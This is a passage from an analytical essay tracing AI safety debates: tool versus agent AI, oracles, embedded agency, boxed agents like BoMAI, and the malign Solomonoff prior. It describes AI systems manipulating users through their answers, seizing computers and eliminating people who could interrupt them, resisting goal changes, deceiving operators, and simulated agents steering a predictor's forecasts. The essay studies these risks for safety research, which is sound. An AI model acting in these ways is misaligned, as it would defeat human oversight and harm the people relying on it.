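The longer program therefore has a planner as well as a predictor. The planner is simpler than AIXI's, with a single maximum instead of a series of maximums and averages. Karnofsky removed only the step in which the machine carries out the winning action.

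The two programs carry different risks. With the short one, a person might ask about a dozen actions. The long one examines every action on the list and shows the one with the highest score, which is likely to be too high. Suppose a million actions are equally good, and the predictor's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed around zero. The top-scoring action will be overrated by nearly five standard deviations on average. If some of the errors are harms that the predictor missed, the search will tend to pick actions with such harms, and the person reading the report has to catch them.

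Karnofsky thought `prediction_function` was the only part that needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. He expected programmers to work out how people make predictions and then run the same method on better hardware with more data. When he asked Tallinn which part of the program worried him, Tallinn also named `prediction_function`.

### What the prediction function might hide

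Karnofsky and Tallinn spent much of the correspondence on this function. Tallinn suspected that a question-answering system would have implicit goals, such as maximizing the chance that its answer was true. He suggested asking the designer of a supposedly safe oracle what would stop it from causing damage while it worked on a very hard question, such as whether P equals NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. In June he proposed that they treat the system as a full AGI, and then argued that this definition made the prediction function "a rug" that hid every potential problem.

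Karnofsky answered that any system that compares actions must be able to estimate an action's consequences without performing it, as people do when they think ahead. He pictured a formula that turns data and an action into a forecast, and he saw no way for such a calculation to interfere with the world.

He is right about AIXI's own predictor, which only adds and divides weights. But that predictor is uncomputable. A real one has to choose which hypotheses to consider and how long to spend on each, and a system that does this well may contain a planner of its own. Neither man had a design for a real predictor, so they were arguing about what an unspecified program would contain.

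Tallinn also worried that someone could write a short "master" program that repeatedly asks the predictor which data to send over the internet to achieve a goal, and then sends it. In his example, the goal was to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that turning the tool into an agent was probably trivial. He had already called the two-line program "enormously dangerous", because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. A greedy owner could develop superweapons and take control of the world before anyone else had a comparable system. He thought the tool would be safe with a well-meaning owner who accepted checks and balances. He compared it to Google Maps, which does not drive a car unless somebody connects it to the controls, and he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to do that.

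By late June they still disagreed about the odds. Tallinn argued that the institute's work would be worthless only if the first AGI was a tool of this kind, its predictions had no side effects, and nobody used it to create another kind of AGI. If these conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, there would be about a 50% chance that all three held. Tallinn put that chance below 10%, and probably below 1%.

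### "Wanting" as a category error

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one of Karnofsky's (2012) objections to the institute was that it neglected the difference between tools and agents. Forum users debated this objection separately under a post that reprinted it, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky compares two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that would score well.

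Karnofsky argued that the tool is instructed to calculate what would maximise P, not to bring about a high P. He therefore considered it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something. It may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, but it has no reason to trick anyone. In his view, this distinguished a tool from the oracles in the institute's discussions, which he took to be either hostile agents locked in a box or agents carefully designed to want to be helpful.

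He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves considering possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. This is close to the claim that anything intelligent consists of a predictor and a planner. If programmers can find where the code moves from scoring actions to executing them, they can make the program display the scored actions instead of carrying any out.

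People had raised three objections with Karnofsky. Some expected AGI to come from a program that rewrote its own code, which they thought would make it an agent. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and produce a new tool. Others said that a system would have to act in order to gather data. He answered that a tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend that people collect more. The third objection was that teams racing for power would choose to build agents. He thought that anyone reckless enough to do so would not take the time to use the institute's safety theory either. He thereby conceded that people may build agents even if tools are safer.

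Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of the critique. According to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser agreed that even if the argument about tools was wrong, the institute had not addressed it clearly in writing.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) identified four components of the longer program that nobody had explained how to build: one to understand what the user wants, one to model the world, a planner to find good plans without examining every possible action, and one to explain the chosen plan to the user.

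The loop over all possible actions cannot run in practice. A 50-step plan with ten options at each step has 10^50 versions. Real route planners skip most routes, and some settle for one that is close to the best. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's cube. A computer can easily check what a series of moves does, but by his account researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. The plan the user sees therefore depends on the search method as well as the score.

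Explaining the plan is also hard. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend moving a pawn, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might be unable to verify that the protein would fold as predicted. Users who are tired of taking answers on trust could ask for plans they can understand. If the tool then predicts how they will react to different explanations and chooses one on that basis, it has a second planner, whose actions are messages to people.

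Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter. A patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and it replies that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and takes his own life, which makes the forecast true and removes the disease at no cost. A tool that values the accuracy of the user's beliefs could choose such a report. One that values only good outcomes might tell a useful lie, and one that values the user's happiness might persuade the user to take drugs.

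Whether this defeats Karnofsky's proposal depends on how the tool produces its report. He had in mind a fixed procedure for summarising a calculation, which does not choose between messages by their effects on the reader. Yudkowsky doubted that such a simple procedure could explain a superhuman plan.

A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed a related ambiguity in the prediction function. It could forecast what happens if people carry out an action, and the search would then ignore the effects of displaying that action. But if it forecasts what happens when the program outputs the action, the search looks for the most effective thing to show people, which makes the program an agent that acts through a screen even though its last line is still `report`.

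Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might be the right design, but he denied that the idea was so obvious that the institute had been negligent not to discuss it. He noted that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good had thought about AI without treating tools as the obvious solution, though a commenter replied that Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins considered them the most likely approach. Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that practically all software works as a tool, since computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval.

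### AIXI as a possible tool

In the same reply, Yudkowsky claimed that Hutter had come to see that AIXI would kill its users. Hutter disputed this claim. Yudkowsky credited the supposed realization to the precision of Hutter's mathematics. Karnofsky responded in the comments that the same precision made AIXI a good way to find out where the danger in a tool would lie.

He asked readers to suppose that programmers had an efficient approximation of AIXI. They would write a program that computes the best policy from Hutter's equation, prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects using AIXI's probabilities. The printing and answering would follow fixed procedures, and the program would have no means of carrying out the policy. People would examine the policy and adjust the utility function until the result looked safe, then implement it by other means. After enough successes,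 they might automate more of the process. Karnofsky thought this would be better than developing a theory of safety beforehand, because people could learn from experiments.

Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's predictor has no human-readable ontology, meaning no known set of objects and properties in which it describes the world. It is a mixture of programs, and users know only which percepts each program predicts. One program might simulate atoms and another something no person would recognise, and the forecast might combine many of them. Similarly, the equation can maximise reward or any other function of the agent's sense data, but users cannot express a goal about the outside world in it.

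In the lever example, someone using AIXI as a tool could learn that pressing the lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. They could not learn from the equation whether pressing it would also break something out of sight, because the equation assigns probabilities only to percepts. The policy would also be hard to read. It specifies an action for every possible sequence of percepts, so with two possible percepts and a horizon of 30 cycles, it has about a billion entries, each just an output signal.

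A tool that could describe the outside world would still have to choose what to mention. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A useful report would have to mention that loss, but no report can list every effect of a plan. Choosing the important effects requires knowing what people value. Designers who built a tool to avoid that problem would still face it when writing the reporting procedure.

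Karnofsky accepted that these problems were not trivial, but said ordinary software had often solved them. He gave the example of Google Maps, which works from limited inputs and does not think like a person, yet shows a route that people can understand and check. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps was far simpler than a human brain. He added that the winning entry in a contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations blended 107 algorithms and was much harder to interpret. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good interfaces for understanding it. He asked for examples of software that had needed proofs of safety in advance, and another commenter offered cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation system.

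Yudkowsky's objections are convincing against AIXI, whose hypotheses can be any programs. He agreed that not every system would have AIXI's difficulties, and a predictor that described the world in human terms would avoid some of them. In the wireheading arguments, the predictor works perfectly and the planner causes the harm, but in Yudkowsky's answer the problem is that the people who rely on the predictor cannot tell what it knows, even though nothing carries out its plans automatically.

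### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI", according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define it as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. They consider physical security, which addresses the danger that an oracle might act other than by answering questions. But a confined oracle can still manipulate people through its answers, so they also discuss social engineering and which questions are safe to ask. They also consider utility indifference, which adjusts an AI's goals so that it has no reason to cause or prevent a particular event.

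Karnofsky complained that this paper assumes an oracle has a utility function. Yudkowsky had defended that assumption in an earlier essay, arguing that very few of the beliefs a system could hold are correct, so a system that reaches correct beliefs must be optimising for correctness. Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* repeats the argument. Solomonoff's predictor is a counterexample if "optimising" means acting on the world, since it improves its forecasts without comparing actions.

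Tallinn explained Bostrom's classification of AI systems to Karnofsky in 2011, before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. An oracle answers questions, a genie fulfils wishes, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world. The book also discusses tools. Genies and sovereigns are designed to act, so a mistake in their goals can do harm without anyone approving a plan. The dangers of oracles and tools are less obvious.

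*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, quotes passages in which Bostrom warns that even an oracle that works exactly as intended could give its operator immense power. The operator might misuse that power or be harmed by the answers. Bostrom therefore thinks it important to decide which questions people may ask, in what order, and who receives the answers. He also considers an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts that answering would be catastrophic. An oracle with goals might also manipulate users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it more predictable, as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent does with the delusion box.

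Bostrom worried mainly about how a tool would search for an answer. Software that solves very hard problems may have to plan its own search, and it might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. If it carried out that plan, the catastrophe would happen before the user saw any report. Since agent-like behaviour might arise from the search anyway, he thought it would be better to build an agent deliberately, so that programmers could more easily see which criteria determine its output.

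This scenario requires a search that can act on its surroundings as well as evaluate plans. Karnofsky's loop can only calculate scores, so it would not acquire computers even if its best-scoring plan included doing so. But his loop was too slow to run, and nobody had specified what would replace it. In his slides *AI safety*, Armstrong listed tool AI among the proposed solutions and suggested, as a possible flaw, that tools might turn into maximisers. He later proposed a "counterfactual oracle", whose reward depends only on answers that nobody reads, to remove the incentive to manipulate people.

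### Why people might prefer agents

Gwern argued that even if someone built a safe tool, people would replace it with an agent, because agents are more useful and learn better. Commenters on Karnofsky's objection had already made the economic part of this argument in 2012, pointing to self-driving cars, autopilots and high-frequency trading.

Gwern used Amdahl's law to explain why the pressure to remove a human overseer grows as the machine improves. The law limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one of its steps. If the overseer accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only make the whole process twice as fast. A machine ten times faster would reduce the total time to 55% of the original, and the overseer would then account for about 91% of the new total. Human judgement may also stop helping. In "advanced chess", where people play with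 computer assistance, players at first improved on the computer's choices. By Gwern's account, victories increasingly came from human mistakes from around 2007, including clicks on the wrong square.

The argument about learning challenges Karnofsky's fixed dataset. Suppose a system has to find, to within 0.001, the point between 0 and 1 where a label changes from "no" to "yes". It needs roughly 1,000 randomly chosen examples, but only ten if it can choose each one itself, because it can halve the remaining interval every time. Gwern also pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

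He also offered a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing but communicate, and in that case it is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and a horizon long enough to make exploring worthwhile.

But Gwern defines an action very broadly. The definition includes a neural network's choice of which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to compute before answering. A network can learn to make these choices while being trained only to predict, and it would still be a tool by Karnofsky's definition because it doesn't act in the world. These examples show that a predictor benefits from controlling its own computation. The examples of collecting new data and experimenting in the real world support Gwern's conclusion better, since a tool would have to ask people to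 do both.

Gwern linked to an opposing view in Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that specialised tools will outcompete agents economically despite agents' advantages. Gwern also conceded that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents. Karnofsky's earlier reply to the objection about a race for power applies here, since a strong incentive to build agents may be a reason for security measures to stop people from building them. The incentive is not evidence that a tool is dangerous while it remains a tool.

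Gwern challenged Karnofsky more directly by describing Google Maps as a "secret agent". Many drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic it is meant to predict and can make congestion worse. Gwern assumed that Google also tests different versions on its users to increase use of the service. The software displays routes and leaves the driving to people, as Karnofsky said, but the company and the drivers complete a loop that acts on the world and learns from the results.

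### Who thought the predictor was harmless

Nobody in this dispute defended the harmless-predictor view without qualification. Karnofsky came closest, believing that a predictor would have no aims of its own and no reason to deceive its users, even with a search attached, but he also believed that its owner could use it to conquer the world. Tallinn rejected the first claim because he did not trust the prediction function's inner workings. Yudkowsky said that Bostrom viewed oracles more favourably than he did, but Bostrom still expected serious danger from their use. Gwern thought it would be hard to keep tools from becoming agents. He later added that the worry about planning inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well the language model GPT-3 could imitate agents.

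AIXI had little to do with the proposal's origin. Karnofsky started from ordinary software such as Google Maps and turned to AIXI only after Yudkowsky mentioned it as an unusually precise design. The debate focused on Karnofsky's longer program, which has a planner. Most of Yudkowsky's objections concern how that planner searches and how the program reports what it finds, so they apply less clearly to the two-line program, in which people propose the actions. The two-line program is closer to Scientist AI, a much later proposal for a predictor without goals.

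## 2014–2019: What research agendas took from the division

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and concentrated on mathematical research. Nobody had a superhuman machine to experiment on, so MIRI's researchers needed a reason to think they could learn about one by studying an idealised model like AIXI. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) found a precedent in what Eric Drexler called exploratory engineering, which uses known laws to work out what people could build before they have the means to build it. Scientists studied spaceflight this way before the first satellite, and Alan Turing described the powers and limits of computers before working ones existed.

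Muehlhauser and Hibbard proposed to derive the behaviour of whole classes of future agents from their mathematical form. They compared this with Butler Lampson's 1973 paper, which used theoretical models to identify the problem of stopping a program from leaking the data it handles, known as the confinement problem. Security researchers went on to address it. AIXI suited the purpose because it was the first complete formal specification of intelligent behaviour across many domains. Muehlhauser and Hibbard relied on finitely computable variants of AIXI, and they acknowledged that some experts thought approximating it was a poor route to human-level AI. They argued that AIXI-like agents still share an important property with future systems, the need to explore and learn a model of the world.

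The research agendas also responded to the hope that AI would only ever be a tool, citing the automated trading programs that lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million on 1 August 2012. Karnofsky would have called those programs agents because they placed trades without anyone's approval, so the case is better evidence that firms build agents than that tools are dangerous.

A result from exploratory engineering applies to a real system only if the system has the form the proof assumes. Ring and Orseau's wireheading results, which Muehlhauser and Hibbard use as an example, assume a planner, so they don't apply to a system that only outputs forecasts.

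### Induction and interaction

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's research agenda, appeared the same year. It describes six topics, including decision theory, reasoning about smarter successors and designing agents that accept correction. Its model of progress is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because each move leaves the opponent's reply open. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly by searching the full tree of moves and replies. No computer could search that tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts had to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equally clear statement of the problem that an intelligent machine faces in the real world.

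AIXI appears by name in only one topic of the agenda, "realistic world-models". *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) expands this topic and divides it much as AIXI is divided. The "induction problem", taken from Solomonoff, is to predict the next observation, and the "interaction problem", taken from Hutter, is to choose actions that earn reward. For both, a theorist has to decide which environments are possible, how much weight each gets, and how to score an agent in each. AIXI solves the interaction problem, and Soares writes that if real agents faced that problem, building general intelligence would reduce to approximating AIXI.

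He thinks they face a harder one. His main objection to Hutter's scoring is the wireheading argument. He also gives an example of what a fixed horizon does, in which pressing a button gives a reward of −1 now, 10 after h steps, and −100 one step later. A planner with a horizon of h steps calculates a gain of 9 and keeps pressing, although the total reward for each press is −91. The error comes from the planner, since the forecasts are perfect.

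Solomonoff's predictor receives data from a world that it is not part of and has more computing power than anything in that world, whereas a real predictor is a physical process inside the world it predicts. Soares and Fallenstein call the resulting problem naturalized induction. They could not say which worlds such a predictor should consider, what would make a world simple, or how to score the predictor's forecasts.

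Limiting a predictor's computation does not let it model a world that contains it. Suppose a predictor considers only programs that take at most t steps per turn. It needs more than t steps to compare them all, so any world that contains the predictor also takes more than t steps per turn. As Soares points out, the predictor therefore gives zero probability to its own existence.

Soares also asks whether a predictor inside its environment should score better for changing that environment to make it easier to predict. Solomonoff's setting excludes this possibility. Yudkowsky discusses a related case in *AI Alignment*, MIRI's edited transcript of a talk he gave at Stanford. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed that an AI should aim to compress its data better, as scientists do when they find a law behind many observations. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could build a device that emits encrypted bits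 and later reveals the key, so that data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing. Like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, Schmidhuber's AI would use a planner to pursue a predictor's measure of success.

### The anvil

The best-known illustration of AIXI's position outside its world is an agent that drops an anvil on its own head. None of AIXI's hypotheses includes the computation that chooses its actions, and AIXI assumes that this computation will continue unchanged. It might correctly predict that a camera pointed at its hardware would show a crushed box after the anvil fell, but it would still expect to see the picture and choose its next action.

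*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the objection as a dialogue, in which a character called Xia suggests solving the problem with rewards. People could reduce AIXI's reward as it starts to lift the anvil, or reward it for moving away from the rim of a volcano, until it avoids every plausible danger. This might work for dangers that the trainers think of. But AIXI would learn which movements lower its reward while remaining confident that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories, so it might accept an unfamiliar hazard that its trainers had not penalised.

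Defenders of AIXI answered that any learner, including a human, can make a fatal mistake before it has the relevant experience. The counterargument is that more data would fix ignorance, but AIXI is also biased. An agent whose hypotheses all leave out its own computation will keep misunderstanding itself however much it observes.

Soares gives a problem that AIXI's framework cannot describe. An agent can take one prize from a box of ten, or enter a code and take all ten, but finding the code requires a very long calculation. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent's hardware gets too hot. Two agents could enter the same code and get different rewards, because one already knew it and the other overheated while working it out. In Hutter's framework the reward depends only on the history of actions and percepts, so both agents would have to receive the same reward.

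*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats these difficulties as parts of one problem. An embedded agent is smaller than the world it has to model, and the world can alter its parts, which may also work against one another. Two of the survey's main headings, decision theory and embedded world-models, roughly match the planner and the predictor. A third, robust delegation, covers how an agent can trust a successor, a question that does not arise for AIXI because nothing can modify or replace it.

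Embeddedness also makes it harder to keep the predictor and planner apart. To compare two actions, AIXI runs each of its programs with the first action as input and again with the second. If the agent is a deterministic part of the world, only one of those actions will occur, and an accurate model of the world already includes the agent's choice. Soares and Fallenstein note that nobody has a satisfactory account of what "would happen" if the agent did something it will not do. The planner therefore needs forecasts of the results of impossible actions, and Solomonoff's theory of prediction provides no way to make them.

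For years these objections rested mostly on informal argument. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the buttons. They studied a variant, joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its percepts. In their test environment, each percept repeats the agent's last action. They proved that some sequences of actions prevent joint AIXI's predictor from ever learning this rule, although ordinary AIXI learns it. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment. The failure requires an adversarial choice of actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would choose such a sequence itself.

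Wyeth and Hutter view reflective AIXI more favorably. MIRI's researchers built it around an oracle that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. This puts the agent in the same class as the environments it considers, so an environment can contain a copy of the agent. The design still assumes unlimited computation.

According to the anvil objection, the predictor is wrong about itself. In the example, this mainly makes the agent a danger to itself. MIRI worried that such errors would make a powerful agent unreliable. The objection neither supports nor refutes the view that a predictor without a planner is harmless.

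### Death as missing probability

Hutter and his colleagues also used AIXI to prove results about safety. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) list extensions of AIXI that deal with problems including goal alignment, self-modification, self-duplication and interaction between several agents. They concede that AIXI leaves out some aspects of reasoning. For example, AIXI is assumed to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it could never be unsure of the 50th digit of π, while a real reasoner is unsure until they calculate it.

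One of these extensions starts from the predictor's probabilities, which fall slightly short of 1 because some programs stop producing output. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing amount as the probability that the agent dies. If ν is an environment, h the history so far and a the next action, that probability is

$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

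An agent that receives no percept can take no further action, which matches the ordinary meaning of death fairly well. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death in this sense exactly like a permanent state that gives a reward of 0 in every cycle. AIXI therefore assigns death a value, even though its designers never specified one.

Whether a reward-maximising agent avoids death can depend on how its designers number the rewards. Suppose an agent that knows its environment can live for ten more cycles at 0.3 per cycle, or die now. Living is worth 3 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −7 and dying is still worth 0, so it dies. Subtracting a constant usually makes no difference to a reward-maximiser, but here it lowers the value of living without changing the value of dying. Martin and colleagues prove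 that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are never negative, and seeks it when they are all negative.

They tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire. A machine with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself further. They acknowledge that such a machine would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

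AIXI itself, which has to learn its environment, becomes overconfident. Suppose it gives equal weight to two environments that are identical except that one has a 10% chance of killing it in each cycle. Each cycle it survives multiplies the weight of the risky environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. After 20 cycles it gives the safe environment about 89% of the weight, even if it is actually in the risky one. Only its own death could correct it, and it cannot learn from that. If it could also jump off a cliff, it might keep believing that the fall would kill it, because it never jumps.

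These results weaken the anvil objection, since AIXI can represent death as the end of its percepts, though it still can't represent an injury that leaves it running but changes how it thinks. The results also complicate the idea that reward alone determines whether an agent is dangerous, since moving the rewards below zero reverses the agent's attitude to death only because the predictor's probabilities sum to less than 1.

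### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter, describes BoMAI (boxed myopic AI), a variant of AIXI designed to have no incentive to influence the world outside a sealed room. A human operator sits in the room with the computer, reads what it displays and enters rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent's planner counts only reward from the current episode. Nothing the agent causes outside can affect its reward before the door opens, so it gains nothing by seeking power there.

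This reasoning assumes that the agent's predictor correctly models where its reward comes from. Two models might fit past episodes equally well. In one, the reward is whatever the operator types during the episode. In the other, it is whatever number some memory cell holds later, after people outside have had time to change it. An agent that believed the second model would have a reason to influence events outside, despite its short horizon.

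BoMAI's designers dealt with this by changing the prior to penalise models for the memory they use to simulate an episode. A model of the room alone should need less memory than one that also follows the outside world, so a severe enough penalty favours the room-only model. Their theorem explicitly assumes this difference in memory. Under that assumption, as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually settles permanently on models that give it no incentive to affect the outside world.

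BoMAI explores by sometimes handing control to a human mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Its designers prove that this exploration becomes rare and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. These guarantees apply to the long run and do not rule out an early disaster. The algorithm is also intractable, and its designers hoped that others could carry its safety features over to practical systems. They worked within AIXI's framework but did not assume that the predictor would be safe. BoMAI needs the box and the short horizon to restrain its planner, and a modified prior to keep its predictor from learning a dangerous model.

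### How much AIXI explains

It is harder to establish whether AIXI made researchers concentrate on agents than whether they used it. Their writing from the time is better evidence than later recollections, such as the account the pseudonymous writer janus gave in 2022. The main arguments in MIRI's texts can be sorted by whether they would still hold without AIXI.

| Claim about advanced agents | Reason given | Does it need AIXI? |
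|---|---|---|
| They will compete with people for resources | Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources | No |
| They will resist changes to their goals | A changed agent would do less to achieve the present goals | No |
| They will act as if they have a utility function | Otherwise they would make choices that plainly waste resources | No |
| They may take control of their reward | The agents that score highest on Legg and Hutter's measure control their input | No, since any capable planner that values its input would serve |
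| A theory of learning must place the agent inside its world | Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI stand outside theirs | Largely |

Soares and Fallenstein open their agenda with the claim that most goals would give an AI certain drives, which they take from Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper. They cite Bostrom for the conclusion that such agents would deceive their operators. They bring in AIXI only later, when they ask how to define the problem a learning agent faces.

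For the third claim, Yudkowsky relied on expected-utility theory. In one of his examples, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of bets is the first pair with a coin flip beforehand. Someone with both preferences would pay a penny before the flip to switch to the $5 million bet, then another penny after winning the flip to switch back. Yudkowsky concluded that sufficiently advanced agents will act as if they had consistent probabilities and a utility function. He said this was why MIRI discussed such agents in terms of utility functions rather than reinforcement-learning methods such as Q-learning.

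Expected-utility theory also accounts for much of the division itself. Decades before AIXI, it separated how likely an outcome is from how good it is. Hutter added a universal method for finding the probabilities and a reward that the agent receives as part of its input. MIRI's researchers could therefore have divided an agent into beliefs and goals without reading his work.

Reinforcement learning gave other researchers a separate route to the same concerns. In 2013 DeepMind showed a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. That year Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase, cheat on its reward, or experiment dangerously while learning. These problems can arise without Solomonoff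 induction or unlimited computing power. The paper also covers systems that make confident mistakes on data unlike their training data, which a pure predictor can do too.

But the success of reinforcement learning came too late to explain the earlier focus on agents. Yudkowsky said in his talk that MIRI had only recently begun to ask what would follow if advanced AI resembled modern machine learning. The two causes are also connected, and AIXI may have influenced safety research partly through the people who made reinforcement learning work. Shane Legg, who studied under Hutter, co-founded DeepMind, and Joel Veness and David Silver, who worked on the practical version of AIXI, helped develop the Atari system.

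Researchers expected companies to build agents because agents would be economically valuable. Muehlhauser and Hibbard predicted that automation would bring tremendous gains, and Gwern's argument about slow human overseers supports the same expectation. But economic value does not explain why theorists divided an agent into a predictor and a planner, since a firm that wants an automated trader does not care whether the two are separate.

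AIXI most clearly influenced how MIRI's researchers posed technical problems. Soares took his two problems from Solomonoff and Hutter. One researcher who worked for MIRI suggested in a forum discussion first designing a safe AI around Solomonoff induction, then asking whether practical methods such as deep learning predict well enough to replace it. This plan makes sense only if the predictor is a part that engineers can swap. A critic in the same discussion thought the work was probably wasted, because real systems would contain nothing resembling a Solomonoff predictor. Yudkowsky called AIXI "the perfect rolling sphere of our field", comparing it to the idealised objects in physics problems, but he listed it under older work and basics.

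Expected-utility theory explains MIRI's focus on agents better than AIXI does, though AIXI gave that focus a precise mathematical form. Neither influence required anyone to believe that a predictor is harmless. MIRI's agenda does not defend that belief, and it mostly does not consider a predictor as a complete system. Paul Christiano was already working on an approach closer to such a system, in which a machine learns to imitate how people act and answer questions. Yudkowsky described it in his talk as "a very strange way of looking at the world" and did not expect it to work, though he added that his own ideas had been far worse after the same few years of effort.

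## 2016–2019: The argument that a perfect predictor can be steered by its own hypotheses

Christiano's approach needed machines that could predict what people would do. In his 2016 essay "What does the universal prior actually look like?", he argued that people who relied on forecasts from Solomonoff's ideal predictor might end up serving the goals of someone living inside one of the predictor's hypotheses. Researchers call this possibility the malign prior. It is the most direct challenge to the view that a predictor alone is harmless, because this predictor has no planner and receives no reward.

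### Agents inside a program

Christiano imagines that people in 2020 feed the predictor a stream of bits from a camera and use its forecasts to make economically important decisions. Some of the programs that reproduce the bits seen so far compute entire universes. The universal prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, and a universe with simple laws takes very little code. Christiano guesses that Turing machines with only two to four states could produce universes that support life.

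If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent agents may evolve and come to control most of it. They may discover that a very short program describes their physics. They would then know that anyone who predicts with the universal prior gives weight to that program, so the agents' actions affect the forecasts.

The program's output depends on which part of its simulated universe it reads. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), which expands Christiano's argument, gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, every hour starting in 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. Anyone who could move the iron could choose its output. The agents cannot see which place the program reads, but they can estimate which places take the fewest bits to specify and take control of those.

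To gain influence, the agents simulate other civilisations that might use such a predictor, work out what its sensors would record, and print the same bits. Their program survives every update because its output matches the data. When an important decision depends on the forecast, they print something else. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, an early follow-up, describes how they could get this chance if people asked the predictor what a person in a sealed room would write after thinking for a year. If people acted on the forecast immediately, the true answer would arrive a year too late to prevent the mistake.

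### Why the wrong hypothesis might have more weight

The true hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and reads the camera. The laws of physics may be short, but the program also has to specify which planet the camera is on, where on that planet it is, and how it turns light into bits. Christiano expects this to take many bits, since nothing in the laws of physics singles out the camera.

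The agents find the camera themselves, so their program doesn't need to contain directions to it. They ignore the insides of stars and lifeless planets and look only for predictors that inform important decisions. The agents' choice among those predictors still adds to the program's length, but there are far fewer of them than there are places in the universe. Christiano calls this advantage the anthropic update. Xu guesses that between one in a billion and one in a million universes use a version of the prior that favours a given group of agents, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Agents who concentrate on those cases would gain about 30 to 40 bits.

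The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works. Nobody knows the real ones.

| What the program has to specify | True hypothesis | Hypothesis with agents |
|---|---|---|
| A universe's laws and starting state | 150 bits | 100 bits |
| Where to read the output and how to decode it | 250 bits | 60 bits |
| That the agents decide to influence predictors | None | 20 bits |
| Which predictor they choose to imitate | None | 200 bits |
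| Total | 400 bits | 380 bits |

The 20 bits in the third row stand for a one-in-a-million chance that the agents bother. The ratio of the two weights is

$$\frac{2^{-380}}{2^{-400}} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

Both programs have matched all the data, so updating leaves this ratio unchanged. If these were the only two hypotheses, the predictor would give the agents' false bit a probability of about 99.9999%. A small error in any row can reverse this conclusion. For example, if specifying where to read the agents' output took 30 more bits, their total would be 410 and the true hypothesis would be favoured by about 1,000 to 1.

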